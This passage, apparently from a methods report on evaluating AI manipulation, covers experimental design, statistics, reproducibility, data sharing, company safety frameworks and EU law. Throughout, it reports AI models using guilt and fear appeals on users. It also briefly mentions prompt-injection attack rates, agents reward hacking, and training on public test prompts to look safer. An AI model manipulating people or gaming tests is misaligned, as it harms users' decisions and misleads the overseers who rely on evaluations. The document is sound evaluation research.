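To measure manipulation itself, a tester would have to randomise the manipulative cue and keep the facts the same. Neither comparison above does this. The steering conditions differed in how far the model could misinform people, and the eight strategies differed in how many facts the model supplied.

Suppose the investment platform wants to know how much a remark about a user's children adds to a case for the riskier fund. The tester could proceed as follows:

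1. Fix a list of accurate facts about the two funds and have the model present all of them in every conversation about the funds.
2. Assign each user at random to one of three groups. The first discusses an irrelevant topic, the second receives the facts and a neutral sentence, and the third receives the facts and the remark about the children, at the same length.
3. Check the transcripts to make sure that the facts did not vary and that the guilt trip appears only in the third group.
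4. Compare the groups on one outcome chosen in advance, such as the share of users who move most of their savings.

The results might look like this.

| Group | Share who choose the riskier fund |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant topic | 20% |
| Facts and a neutral sentence | 35% |
| Facts and a guilt trip | 41% |

In this invented example, the usual comparison between the first and last groups would give an effect of 21 percentage points, of which only six come from the guilt trip. If a developer removed the guilt trip, the model would still change many people's minds. Reporting that efficacy had fallen from 21 points to 15 would understate the improvement, because all of the manipulative effect would be gone.

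Real conversations make this harder, because a guilt trip changes what the user says next, and the user's reply changes which facts come up. A tester can avoid this by adding the cue only to the last message before the final rating, which isolates the effect of a single cue but misses any pressure that builds up. The tester can also allow the cue throughout and accept that the result includes its knock-on effects. The single-message version is probably the better place to start, because a null result from the longer version would be difficult to explain.

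Small effects also need many participants. To compare two groups whose true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ on how likely the test should be to detect a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 41% at the conventional threshold (p below 0.05), a study needs about 1,020 people per group.

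Researchers disagree about whether this is strict enough. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, because false alarms could set bad precedents in a young field. It allows some leeway for preregistered studies (those with plans published in advance) with more than 1,000 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They keep the threshold at 0.05 but want at least a 95% chance of detecting any effect large enough to matter.

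For the guilt trip, the two standards need similar numbers of people. The first, with an 80% chance of detection, needs about 1,740 per group, and the second about 1,690. The choice matters more when interpreting the results. Akbulut and colleagues compared steering conditions with the cards 24 times. After their correction for multiple tests, 14 comparisons have a p-value below 0.05. Ten of those are also below 0.005, none of them in health. A tester who wants to claim that a model manipulates people should probably use the stricter threshold, and one who wants to claim that it doesn't should use the larger chance of detection together with an equivalence test.

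*Principles and Guidelines* also asks for a single primary outcome, so that researchers can't pick the most striking of several. The 2026 persuasion study met this standard, with one preregistered outcome for opinions and one for donations. Akbulut and colleagues reported four main outcomes in each subject. These show more of the model's influence, but a developer could accurately quote either the 4.8 from finance or the 1.04 from health.

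### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes varied between countries in every subject and on every measure. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in Britain and the United States differed from each other in only five of 12. Participants in India were more likely to sign petitions or spend their bonus in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

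The researchers conclude that testers should measure manipulation wherever people will use a model. This is sensible, but their comparisons between countries combine results from the different conditions, so they do not show that the model was more effective in one country than in another. Suppose 10% of people in one country donate after reading the cards and 15% after talking to the model, while in another country the figures are 30% and 35%. A much larger share of people donate in the second country, but the conversation adds five percentage points in both. To find a difference in the model's effect, a tester has to compare these gaps between countries. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, that takes about four times as many people as testing the main effect.

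The experiments differed in topic as well as in the participants' nationality. Americans discussed issues such as public broadcasting, while Indians discussed farm subsidies and the rights of gig workers. To compare countries, a tester would need at least one topic that all of them share.

### Stakes, time and the people left out

Ethical limits kept the stakes low. In the British and American finance experiments, participants could lose at most half of a £1 or $1 bonus. Low stakes may make people easier to influence, because they have less reason to check what they hear, or harder to influence, because a warning about an invented fund isn't very frightening. Testers don't know the direction of the error, so they can't correct for it.

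Vaccaro and colleagues face the same problem with dangerous tasks, and suggest testing how well results on one safe task predict results on another. They would extend the findings to a dangerous task only if the predictions for similar safe tasks explained more than a quarter of the variation in new data. A manipulation tester could do the same with increasing amounts of money. If the effects at $1 predict those at $10 and $50, the tester has more reason to expect them at $500. The three subject areas that Akbulut and colleagues tested would be a poor starting point, since they found that success in one did not predict success in another.

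The experiments were also short. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the median persuasive conversation about politics took 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Opinions measured immediately after a chat are therefore weak evidence of lasting influence. But a user who moves her savings during the conversation may lose them even if she changes her mind the following week. Repeated conversations might also sustain an effect, which these experiments did not test.

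The participants were adults who had signed up for online studies and agreed to take part. This excludes many of the people whose manipulation is most worrying, such as people in a mental health crisis or lonely people who talk to a companion chatbot every night. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing. They used only text, so the results don't cover a voice that sounds upset when the user tries to leave. According to King, Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images, and is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

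### Simulated users and real people

Simulated users would avoid many of these limits, because nobody can be hurt and a tester can run thousands of conversations overnight. Akbulut and colleagues used them alongside people in public policy, and gave the simulated users high or low expertise and high or low resistance to the model's suggestions. The table shows the share of replies that contained a manipulative cue.

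| | Real participants | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Ratio | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The model used more than twice as many cues with simulated users as with real people, but the users' behaviour may not be the only reason. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they could instruct the model to be more adversarial when no real person would see its replies. If they did so here, the instructions account for some of the gap. A fair comparison would keep the instructions identical and change only the user.

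The ratio between the two conditions was similar for both kinds of user. Simulated conversations may therefore be good enough to show which of two prompts produces more cues, even if their rates are far too high. This is only one comparison, with one model and two conditions, so a tester should repeat it before relying on it.

Using simulated users to measure efficacy is much riskier. The instructions for the simulated user with low expertise and low resistance included a tendency to accept the model's advice, so when it does accept the advice, the result mostly reflects those instructions. A tester can make a model look more or less influential by changing the mix of personalities.

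Testers could check simulated users against experiments with people. For example, they could try the eight strategies from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues on simulated users and see whether the information strategy is the most persuasive and moral reframing is less persuasive than the basic prompt. The check should also include cases where people did not respond, such as the policy experiments, in which explicit steering greatly increased the number of cues without a detectable increase in influence. A good simulated user should reproduce that result. The simulated user in CogManip might well fail to do so, because its resistance fell almost in step with the model's manipulation score.

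## Repeating the result and sharing the data

Akbulut and colleagues changed one of their findings after publication. They first reported no significant association between the model's manipulative cues and participants' later actions, such as signing a petition or donating. In a later version, based on the same experiments, they report that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in behaviour as well as in belief. In a footnote, they attribute the change to a data filtering error that they had found and corrected.

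Many people use "reproducibility" to describe separate problems, such as a rerun of a test giving a different score or a second study reaching a different conclusion. Checking for each problem requires different materials.

| | Rerun the analysis on the same data | Rerun the test on the same model | Repeat the study with new prompts or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the published number follow from the records? | Does the model get the same score again? | Does the finding hold beyond the original test? |
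| Materials | Raw conversations, labels, exclusions and code | Prompts, system prompt, exact model version, sampling settings, number of runs, and the judge's version and instructions | Definition, study materials, written procedure and a preregistered plan |
| Expected agreement | Exact | Close, allowing for randomness in the replies | Looser, allowing also for the new prompts or people |
| What a mismatch suggests | An error, or a choice nobody recorded | A changed model or setting | Chance, or a finding that depended on the original prompts or people |

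The system prompt is the set of instructions that a company or tester gives the model before the conversation starts. A rerun without it may in effect test a different product. The model's name alone isn't enough to identify what was tested, because a developer can update a model without changing its name. Testers should record the dated identifier they sent to the provider. Even careful researchers can make mistakes here, as the conflicting model names in Zaman and colleagues' paper show.

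If the developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run the test on it again, but another team can still label the saved replies with a new judge or a new definition. Saved replies also help trace why a score changed. If a new judge gives the old replies a different score, at least part of the change comes from the judge.

Preregistration matters most when someone repeats a study with new participants. Without a plan fixed in advance, the second team could test several outcomes and choose which one to report based on whether it agrees with the original result.

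### The corrected result

The error affected a comparison between the cues in each conversation and the participant's later beliefs and actions. The findings about belief pointed the same way in both versions. But someone who read only the original could conclude that the cues were unrelated to what people did, while the correction suggests that participants were less likely to act as the model encouraged if their conversations included appeals to fear or guilt. The footnote doesn't specify which records the filter had wrongly kept or removed, or how many.

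Outsiders can check much of the rest of the study. Akbulut and colleagues published the number of people with and without each outcome in every condition, which is enough to recalculate the odds ratios. Recalculating the associations with cues requires knowing which cues appeared in each conversation and what that participant then did. The error was in this part of the analysis, which nobody could check from the published tables. The team deserves credit for finding the error and reporting it in the paper.

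The full records would also let readers test whether the results depend on choices that are not errors. In the policy experiments, a participant's belief counted as flipped only if it ended on the other side of 50, while in the health experiments ending at exactly 50 was enough. This difference may not affect the results, but readers need each participant's two ratings to check by applying one rule to both sets of experiments.

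A team that wanted to repeat the whole study would have much of the material it needed, including the texts of the control cards, the descriptions of the funds and supplements, and the survey questions. The original ran on Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform for real-time experiments with people and AI. The team would still need to ask the researchers about some details. For example, Indian participants get an extra ₹180 to invest in the description of the finance task, but ₹60 in the appendix instructions.

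Akbulut and colleagues write that they aim to release their data publicly, but their conclusion gives no date. No other team seems to have published a repeat of the nine experiments.

### Why a score moves

A score can change between two runs of the same model. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a guilt trip in one run and a fair answer in the next. The score can also depend on small differences in prompt wording, the choice of prompts, the judge and, in an experiment, the participants.

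Testers can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, as Kran and colleagues did for DarkBench. The model then nearly always gives its most likely reply, although the way a provider's servers process requests can still cause small differences. But this setting hides tactics the model uses only some of the time. If a model answers a particular prompt with a guilt trip 30% of the time at normal settings, a test at temperature zero will probably record none, even though customers will still see them. Testers who want to describe what customers see should use the same settings as customers and run each prompt several times.

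The result then needs an interval, and the usual formula often makes it too narrow. Suppose a tester collects 500 replies from 100 conversations, with five replies in each, and finds a manipulative cue in 45 of them (9%). If the replies were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 500) = 1.3 percentage points

and the 95% interval would run from 6.5% to 11.5%. But replies in the same conversation are not independent. A model that has started to shame a reluctant user may well continue, while another conversation passes without any pressure at all. The cues might be spread like this.

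| Replies with a cue, out of five | Number of conversations | Total replies with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 45 |

To allow for this, the tester treats each conversation as one observation. The standard deviation of the number of cues per conversation is 1.01. With k conversations of m replies each, the standard error of the rate is

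standard deviation ÷ (m × √k) = 1.01 ÷ (5 × √100) = 2.0 percentage points

The interval now runs from about 5% to 13%. The 500 replies contain about as much information as 200 independent ones would.

When conversations differ in length, resampling is easier. A program draws 100 conversations at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, calculates the rate, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of those rates is the 95% confidence interval. The program must draw whole conversations, because drawing single replies would again treat replies from the same conversation as independent.

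### More runs or more prompts

The same table could describe a test that ran each of 100 fixed prompts five times. The right interval would then depend on the claim. If the claim is about these 100 prompts alone, the only uncertainty is the randomness in the replies, and the margin is about 2 points either side of 9%. The margin rises to about 4 points if the claim is about prompts of this kind in general, because the choice of prompts adds uncertainty.

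Running the 100 prompts many more times would reduce the wider margin only to about 3.4 points, because the sample would still contain only 100 prompts. Using 500 different prompts, with one reply to each, would reduce it to 2.5 points with the same total of 500 replies. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than repeating them, as long as the tester runs some of them repeatedly to measure the randomness.

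Topics can limit a study in the same way. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, each participant discussed one of three policies chosen for their country. The hidden-goal condition had nearly 1,200 participants and at least 5,900 replies, so its cue rate of 8.8% is a precise estimate for those conversations. But a claim about political conversations in general would be based on nine policies at most. We would probably learn more from repeating the study with nine new policies than from repeating it with another 1,200 people and the old policies.

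Clustering also affects a score of zero. If a tester finds no cues in 500 independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (roughly 3 ÷ 500). If the 500 replies come from 100 conversations, it is safer to say that up to about 3% of conversations could contain a cue. Both limits assume that the judge misses no cues.

### What counts as a successful repeat

Statistical significance is a poor test of whether a repeat succeeded when the original effect was small, though readers often use it that way. In the policy experiments, 14.7% of participants donated after explicit steering and 12.1% after reading the cards, a gap of 2.6 points that just missed significance. If the true gap is exactly 2.6 points, a second study of the same size, with about 1,200 people per group, would have only about a 47% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would require about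 2,700 people per group.

Comparing the two estimates directly is more useful. A gap of 0.5 points in the second study would be far from significant, but it would differ from the original by only 2.1 points. Two studies of this size could easily differ by up to 3.8 points by chance. The sensible response would be to combine them and report a smaller, more precise estimate. A second team should decide before it starts how large a difference would count as disagreement.

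### The argument for releasing every response

Most of these checks need item-level data, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish such data by default, wherever it is legal and ethical. The paper defines item-level data as the content of each test item, the test conditions, the model's responses and the score for each one. Every test already produces these records, but testers routinely discard them after calculating the totals.

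The paper's most striking example comes from bAbI, an older test of simple deduction. In one of its tasks, a model reads that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, and has to work out what Jessica fears. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. The questions fell into three groups, which matched the answers almost perfectly. One group contained nearly all the questions whose answer was "wolf", another those whose answer was "sheep", and the third those whose answer was "mouse" or "cat". The scores therefore partly reflected which animal a model was inclined to name, rather than its ability to deduce. Nobody could have seen this from the totals. (The published counts add up to 1,021 questions, although the text mentions 1,000, which is another thing that a shared file could clear up.)

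Something similar could go unnoticed in a manipulation test. For example, most of a model's flagged replies might come from prompts in which the user mentions a child, because the judge labels any reference to family as a guilt trip. Anyone with a table of the prompts, replies and labels could discover this in an afternoon.

Item-level data can also identify weak questions. The researchers calculated how well each item separates models that do well on the rest of the test from models that do badly. One question in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest of the test. For others the correlation was close to zero or negative, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Designers of manipulation tests should use this method more carefully, because a prompt whose scores correlate poorly with the rest may be faulty, or it may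 detect a form of manipulation that the other prompts miss. The weak agreement between tasks that Zaman and colleagues found makes the second explanation quite likely, so someone has to read the replies before deleting the prompt.

To show that sharing is practical, the same researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Its format stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, and records the model's settings. These details would be valuable for studying manipulation, because the same prompt can produce very different replies under different system prompts. The format also allows several scores for each response, so two teams using different definitions could label the same reply.

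### Privacy, secrecy and misuse

One of the two objections the paper discusses is the extra work. It replies that testers have already generated the responses and need only convert, check and upload them. This is fair for a benchmark that runs on written prompts, but it underestimates the work for an experiment with people, where somebody also has to remove personal details from thousands of conversations.

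Privacy is the more serious difficulty in those experiments. Participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues discussed political opinions or health complaints, and answered questions about themselves. UK data protection law treats data about political opinions and health as especially sensitive. Deleting names may not be enough, because someone who mentions her town, job and illness in one chat could be easy to identify.

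Researchers can share much of their data without sharing the chats. A file with one row per participant, listing the condition, both ratings, the actions taken and the cues found in the conversation, would be enough to rerun the analysis that contained the filtering error. Checking whether the cue labels are right requires the text. Approved researchers could read it on a secure system, if participants had agreed to this before the study began. Simulated conversations contain no participants' words, so there is no privacy reason to withhold them.

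*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also addresses the objection that released test items can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A developer could then train a model, deliberately or not, to behave well only on those prompts. The paper replies that developers can filter out items more easily when they know what the items are, and that testers can hold back part of the set, verify who gets access, or delay the release. Filtering depends on the developer's goodwill, so holding back part of the set is the stronger protection.

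Keeping some prompts private also makes contamination measurable. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 prompts, publishes a random half and keeps the rest private. One version of a model manipulates in 9% of replies to both halves. The next version manipulates in 2% of replies to the public prompts and 8% of replies to the private ones. Since the halves were alike, the developer has probably trained on the public prompts, and the real improvement is closer to one percentage point than seven. However, a company could record the private prompts whenever a tester sends them to its servers, so the tester needs either an agreement that it won't or a supply of new prompts.

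Sharing manipulation data carries a further risk, because a file that links thousands of manipulative messages to their effects on people could help someone train a more effective manipulator. A list of replies to a public benchmark adds little to this risk, since anyone can generate similar replies from the prompts. Full conversations with each person's change of belief are much more useful for such training and should be kept under controlled access. Simulated conversations raise no privacy problem, but they may contain more aggressive manipulation than testers would allow with real people.

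Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A bank may not want competitors to read its chatbot's system prompt, and it can't publish its customers' conversations. A trusted third-party auditor could examine both. The auditor would draw the sample, so the bank couldn't choose the conversations, and would publish the counts, the interval and the labelling instructions. The bank could also publish a cryptographic hash of its data when it announces a score. This is a short string calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the conversations, but lets a later auditor confirm that the data are the ones behind the score.

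These arrangements are all worse than open data because readers have to trust whoever controls access, but they are much better than reporting only a single percentage. A sensible default would be to publish the prompts, labels and outcomes, restrict access to the text of conversations with people, and explain why anything is withheld.

### Independent testing and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so some of the most useful evidence should come from outsiders. In late 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results. Some of the attacks they use come from public competitions in which people try to make models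 misbehave.

The news site iAfrica reports that the tests include one for manipulative "dark patterns", but its article on the launch gives no score for it. Anyone who quotes a score from this test should first check what it counts, because DarkBench's categories are broad and a test with narrower ones could rank the same models differently.

The article's use of "manipulation" could easily lead readers to use the wrong figure. Under that heading, it reports that attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. This figure is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. It measures how easily people can manipulate the model, not how often the model manipulates people.

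Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this means outsiders cannot rerun the tests or look for flaws like the one in bAbI. More detailed results would help even if the items stayed private. The tracker's score for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, is an average over 25 scenarios. iAfrica reports a score of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated 4% of the time in all of them. In the first case, replacing one scenario could reduce the score to zero. Publishing the rate for each scenario would distinguish these cases without revealing the scenarios, and the same is true of a score for dark patterns.

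The tracker's benchmarks also differ in how many models they cover. When its newest report was on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse covered 54 models, the one for reward hacking covered 20, and the Gemini report listed eight results. Comparing models by their average across benchmarks could therefore mean comparing results from different tests.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose models it tests. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection suggests the partnership has not kept unfavorable results out of the tracker, but readers should know which benchmarks a tested company helped develop.

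To check a developer's figure, an outside team has to run the developer's own test, with the same model version and settings, and then vary the prompts. A different test does not repeat the original, even if it is independent. Gray Swan wrote its own benchmarks, so a low score for dark patterns on them would neither confirm nor contradict what Google DeepMind found in its experiments with people.

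### A shared set of labelled examples

Researchers still seem to lack a common reference set for comparing manipulation judges. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge on their own replies and eight cues, while Yue and colleagues used other conversations and 15 strategies. If a judge does well on one set and badly on the other, the difference could come from either the definitions or the texts.

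A useful shared set would contain ordinary, borderline and obviously manipulative replies from several models, subjects and countries. Experts would label every reply under more than one definition of manipulation, and the set would keep each expert's label, not just the majority's. The disagreements are worth keeping because a judge can hardly be expected to settle cases on which experts split evenly.

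Random sampling alone would produce too few examples of the rarer cues. If false promises appear in 1% of replies, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, too few to show whether a judge catches 70% of them or 95%. The designers would have to search for more and record how they found them, so that users could still estimate error rates for ordinary conversations. They should also keep part of the set private. Otherwise developers could tune their judges to the published answers, and agreement with the experts would no longer show that a judge can label new replies.

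## Reporting a result so that others can judge it

Most people learn about a developer's manipulation tests from a model card, the summary that a company publishes with a new model, and its account of the tests can be very short. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model changed beliefs more than a control without AI did. The highest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and the model did not reach the company's alert threshold.

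The card doesn't give the control group's rate, so readers can't tell from the odds ratio how many more people changed their minds. It also omits the threshold's value, which they would need to judge how close the model came to it.

### Company rules and thresholds

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. The framework is built around critical capability levels (CCLs), which are abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm without precautions. A model reaches the manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

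The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), keeps this level but still calls it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It also introduces "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and the risk of a model escaping human control, but not manipulation, so a model that did significant harm by manipulating people might not reach any of the framework's levels.

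Testers set an alert threshold below the CCL, which should warn them that a model may reach the CCL before its next full assessment. They can base it on test scores, expert opinion and other information. When a model crosses the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and plans a response. If the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant, the response may include moving the threshold. That may be reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but outsiders can't tell whether it has moved unless they knew its original value.

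"Severe harm" is difficult to express as a test result, and an odds ratio is a poor unit for doing so. Suppose a campaign uses a model to talk to a million people, and the odds ratio is 3.6. If 1% of people would have changed their minds anyway, the model changes about 25,000 more minds. If 50% would have, it changes about 280,000 more. A threshold in percentage points, set for a particular scenario, would be easier to connect to harm. Someone would still have to estimate how many people a misuser could reach and how much harm each changed mind would cause.

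OpenAI, by contrast, has removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Google DeepMind's. The original version required a persuasion rating before release, and GPT-4o received "medium". Samadi observes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that this label covered mixed findings for different modalities, such as text and voice. When OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, it said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may catch abuse after release, but they don't produce a figure to compare with Google DeepMind's. Companies revise these frameworks often (Google DeepMind's has had four versions in two years), so a buyer should check OpenAI's latest one.

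Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on other dangers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, and has no comparable threshold for manipulation, though Anthropic's system cards report tests of related behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation, as well as sections on weapons and cybersecurity.

A company's reporting rules are a poor guide to how its models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme requests, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every persuasion request in the test. Google DeepMind was the only one of the three developers with a manipulation threshold,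 yet its model was the most willing to try, so a buyer who took the threshold as a sign of restraint would have been misled. This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's result, because willingness to persuade is different from success at it.

### What EU law would need

The EU has two sets of rules on manipulation, and they require different evidence. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only when all four of its elements are present.

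| Element of the ban | Evidence that would show it on the investment platform | What most tests offer |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | The chatbot appeals to users' guilt about their children | A count of cues |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Users who receive the appeal weigh fees and risks less well than users who receive only the facts | Usually nothing |
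| A decision that the person would not otherwise have taken | More users move their savings than in a group given the same facts without the appeal | Changes in opinion, or in what people do with a small bonus |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The extra users who moved their savings lose a large amount, or probably will | Nothing, because ethics rules it out |

A cue count is evidence of little more than the use of a technique. An efficacy experiment adds evidence that people changed their minds, but moving from 45 to 55 on a belief scale is not a decision, and giving away part of a $3 bonus is not significant harm. A manipulation score, whether high or low, doesn't prove whether a system is legal.

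To connect the two, someone would have to show all four elements for the same system and the same kind of user. Suppose, as in the earlier invented experiment, that 41% of users choose the riskier fund after the appeal to guilt, and 35% choose it after seeing the same facts without the appeal. About six in every 100 users made a decision they would not otherwise have made, although the comparison can't identify which six. Suppose also that, a year later, the average user in the first group has lost £300 more than the average user in the second. If those six people account for the whole difference, each has lost about £5,000. A court or regulator would have to decide whether that is significant.

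Few ethics committees would approve such an experiment, but companies often compare two versions of a product on real customers, and a platform that had done so might already hold the records. If customers' results had a standard deviation of £5,000, it would need records for about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a £300 difference. The law also covers harm that is only reasonably likely, so the platform's critics could instead combine a smaller experiment on decisions with the fund's known record of losses.

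Article 5 also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Experiments with general samples of online workers provide little evidence about people with these vulnerabilities.

The other set of rules is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can use this voluntary code to show that they meet the Act's obligations. It lists four systemic risks that they must assess, including harmful manipulation. On manipulation, it mainly covers models that help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A campaign that slightly shifted a million voters might therefore be a systemic risk even if no single voter lost much. Article 5 could also apply to harm that isn't systemic, such as one customer being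 pushed into a ruinous investment.

The Code requires rigorous evaluations. Results should be accurate in the setting tested, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. Testers have to draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic misuser could, and developers generally have to involve independent outside evaluators. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary, so the regulator could accept evidence that the public has not seen.

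The requirement that a result hold outside the test may be the hardest to meet. For *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), three people rated the validity of 19 studies of worrying AI properties, including persuasion, and found that none had high external validity. The paper adds that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. A regulator who requires such evidence for manipulation could therefore be asking for an experiment that would be irresponsible to run.

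### Two reporting standards

The Code sets general aims, but testers need something closer to a form they can fill in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) organises 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation into a five-part framework. The right-hand column of the table lists what each part might require of a manipulation result.

| Part | What a manipulation tester would record |
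|---|---|
| Design | The definition, the cues, the intended claim, and the ethics review if people took part |
| Before execution | The main outcome, the control, the judge's validation, any prompts held back, and whether the model might recognise the test |
| Execution | The exact model, system prompt, settings and number of runs, and any departures from the plan |
| Lifecycle | Who can use the data, and whether a newer version has replaced the test |
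| Reporting and publication | Counts and intervals, who ran the test, and whether anyone has repeated it |

Reuel and colleagues don't require testers to complete every field, because people have rarely adopted forms that take so much extra work. Their software collects what testers have already published and flags what is missing. It also records each score with a path from a family of tests down to a single metric. For the odds ratio of 3.6, the path might start with Google DeepMind's manipulation tests, then narrow to its experiments with people, to one subject and country, and finally to the share of beliefs that flipped. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card specifies only that the ratio concerns a change in belief.

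They applied the software to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. When a developer and an outsider reported the same result, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them. These figures may be too pessimistic if the software missed details that testers published elsewhere. But when several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases, so the missing details may well matter.

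The checklist from Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks deals more with whether a test measures the right thing. The first of its eight parts covers the definition and would require a separate rate for each manipulative cue. The second is to control for unrelated abilities, such as following a long role-play prompt.

The next part covers the choice of prompts, which should represent all the situations the claim covers and vary in wording. Anyone who adapts an existing benchmark should explain the changes and compare results on both versions. The remaining parts cover contamination, statistical comparisons, error analysis and the argument that the test is valid.

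A tester needs both standards because they address different faults. A fully documented test could still count every friendly reply as manipulation, and an excellent definition doesn't help an outside team that lacks the system prompt. A January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, also gives guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. It applies to cue counts but wasn't written for experiments with people.

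### The Gemini 3 Pro report, item by item

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has a section of about three pages on manipulation, much more than a typical model card. It concludes that the model has some ability to influence people but does not reach the CCL. The table shows how that section does on ten items and what Akbulut and colleagues supplied four months later.

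| Item | Mark | Manipulation section, November 2025 | Paper, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Partly reported | Separates propensity from efficacy, but does not list the cues it counts | Defines eight cues |
| Threshold | Partly reported | Gives the wording of the CCL, but no value for the alert threshold | Gives odds ratios, but no threshold |
| Control | Reported | Cards with common arguments for or against a position | Full text of the cards |
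| Sample | Partly reported | 610 people in Britain; topics not named | 10,101 people, three countries, three subjects |
| Judge error | Absent | An automated count of cues, with no error rates | Three checks against human labels |
| Interval | Partly reported | States which differences were significant, without intervals in the text | Counts for each condition |
| Model version | Partly reported | Compares the final version with Gemini 2.5 Pro; no dated identifiers or settings | Names Gemini 3 Pro |
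| Elicitation | Partly reported | Model told to persuade and given optional manipulative tactics; no prompt text | Separates a hidden goal from an order to use cues |
| Data access | Absent | No data or study materials | Study materials; data promised |
| Outside review | Partly reported | Ethics committee of outside academics; unnamed testers sent about 75,000 prompts | A method that others can repeat |

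The most serious omission is the value of the alert threshold. According to the section, the results did not come near it, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card later gave Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio as 3.6. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.8 for strengthened beliefs in finance with the same model. The cards used as the control for finance were a weak comparison, which could explain the higher figure. But readers can't tell whether 4.8 would have crossed the threshold, or whether the threshold applies to finance.

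Reporting an interval would also help here. Suppose all 610 people counted towards the ratio of 3.6, and 30% of the control group changed their minds. With 421 people in the group that talked to the model and 189 in the control group, the 95% interval would run from about 2.5 to 5.2. If the threshold were 4, the estimate would be below it, but the top of the interval would be well above it. A developer therefore has to say which one it compares with the threshold. The top of the interval is the more cautious choice for a safety decision.

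The report also found no significant difference in efficacy between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear whether 421 people talked to each model or 421 were split between the two. If about half of the participants changed their minds, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points with 421 people per model and nearly 10 with 421 in total. The result is therefore compatible with a fairly large increase in efficacy. An equivalence test would have been more informative.

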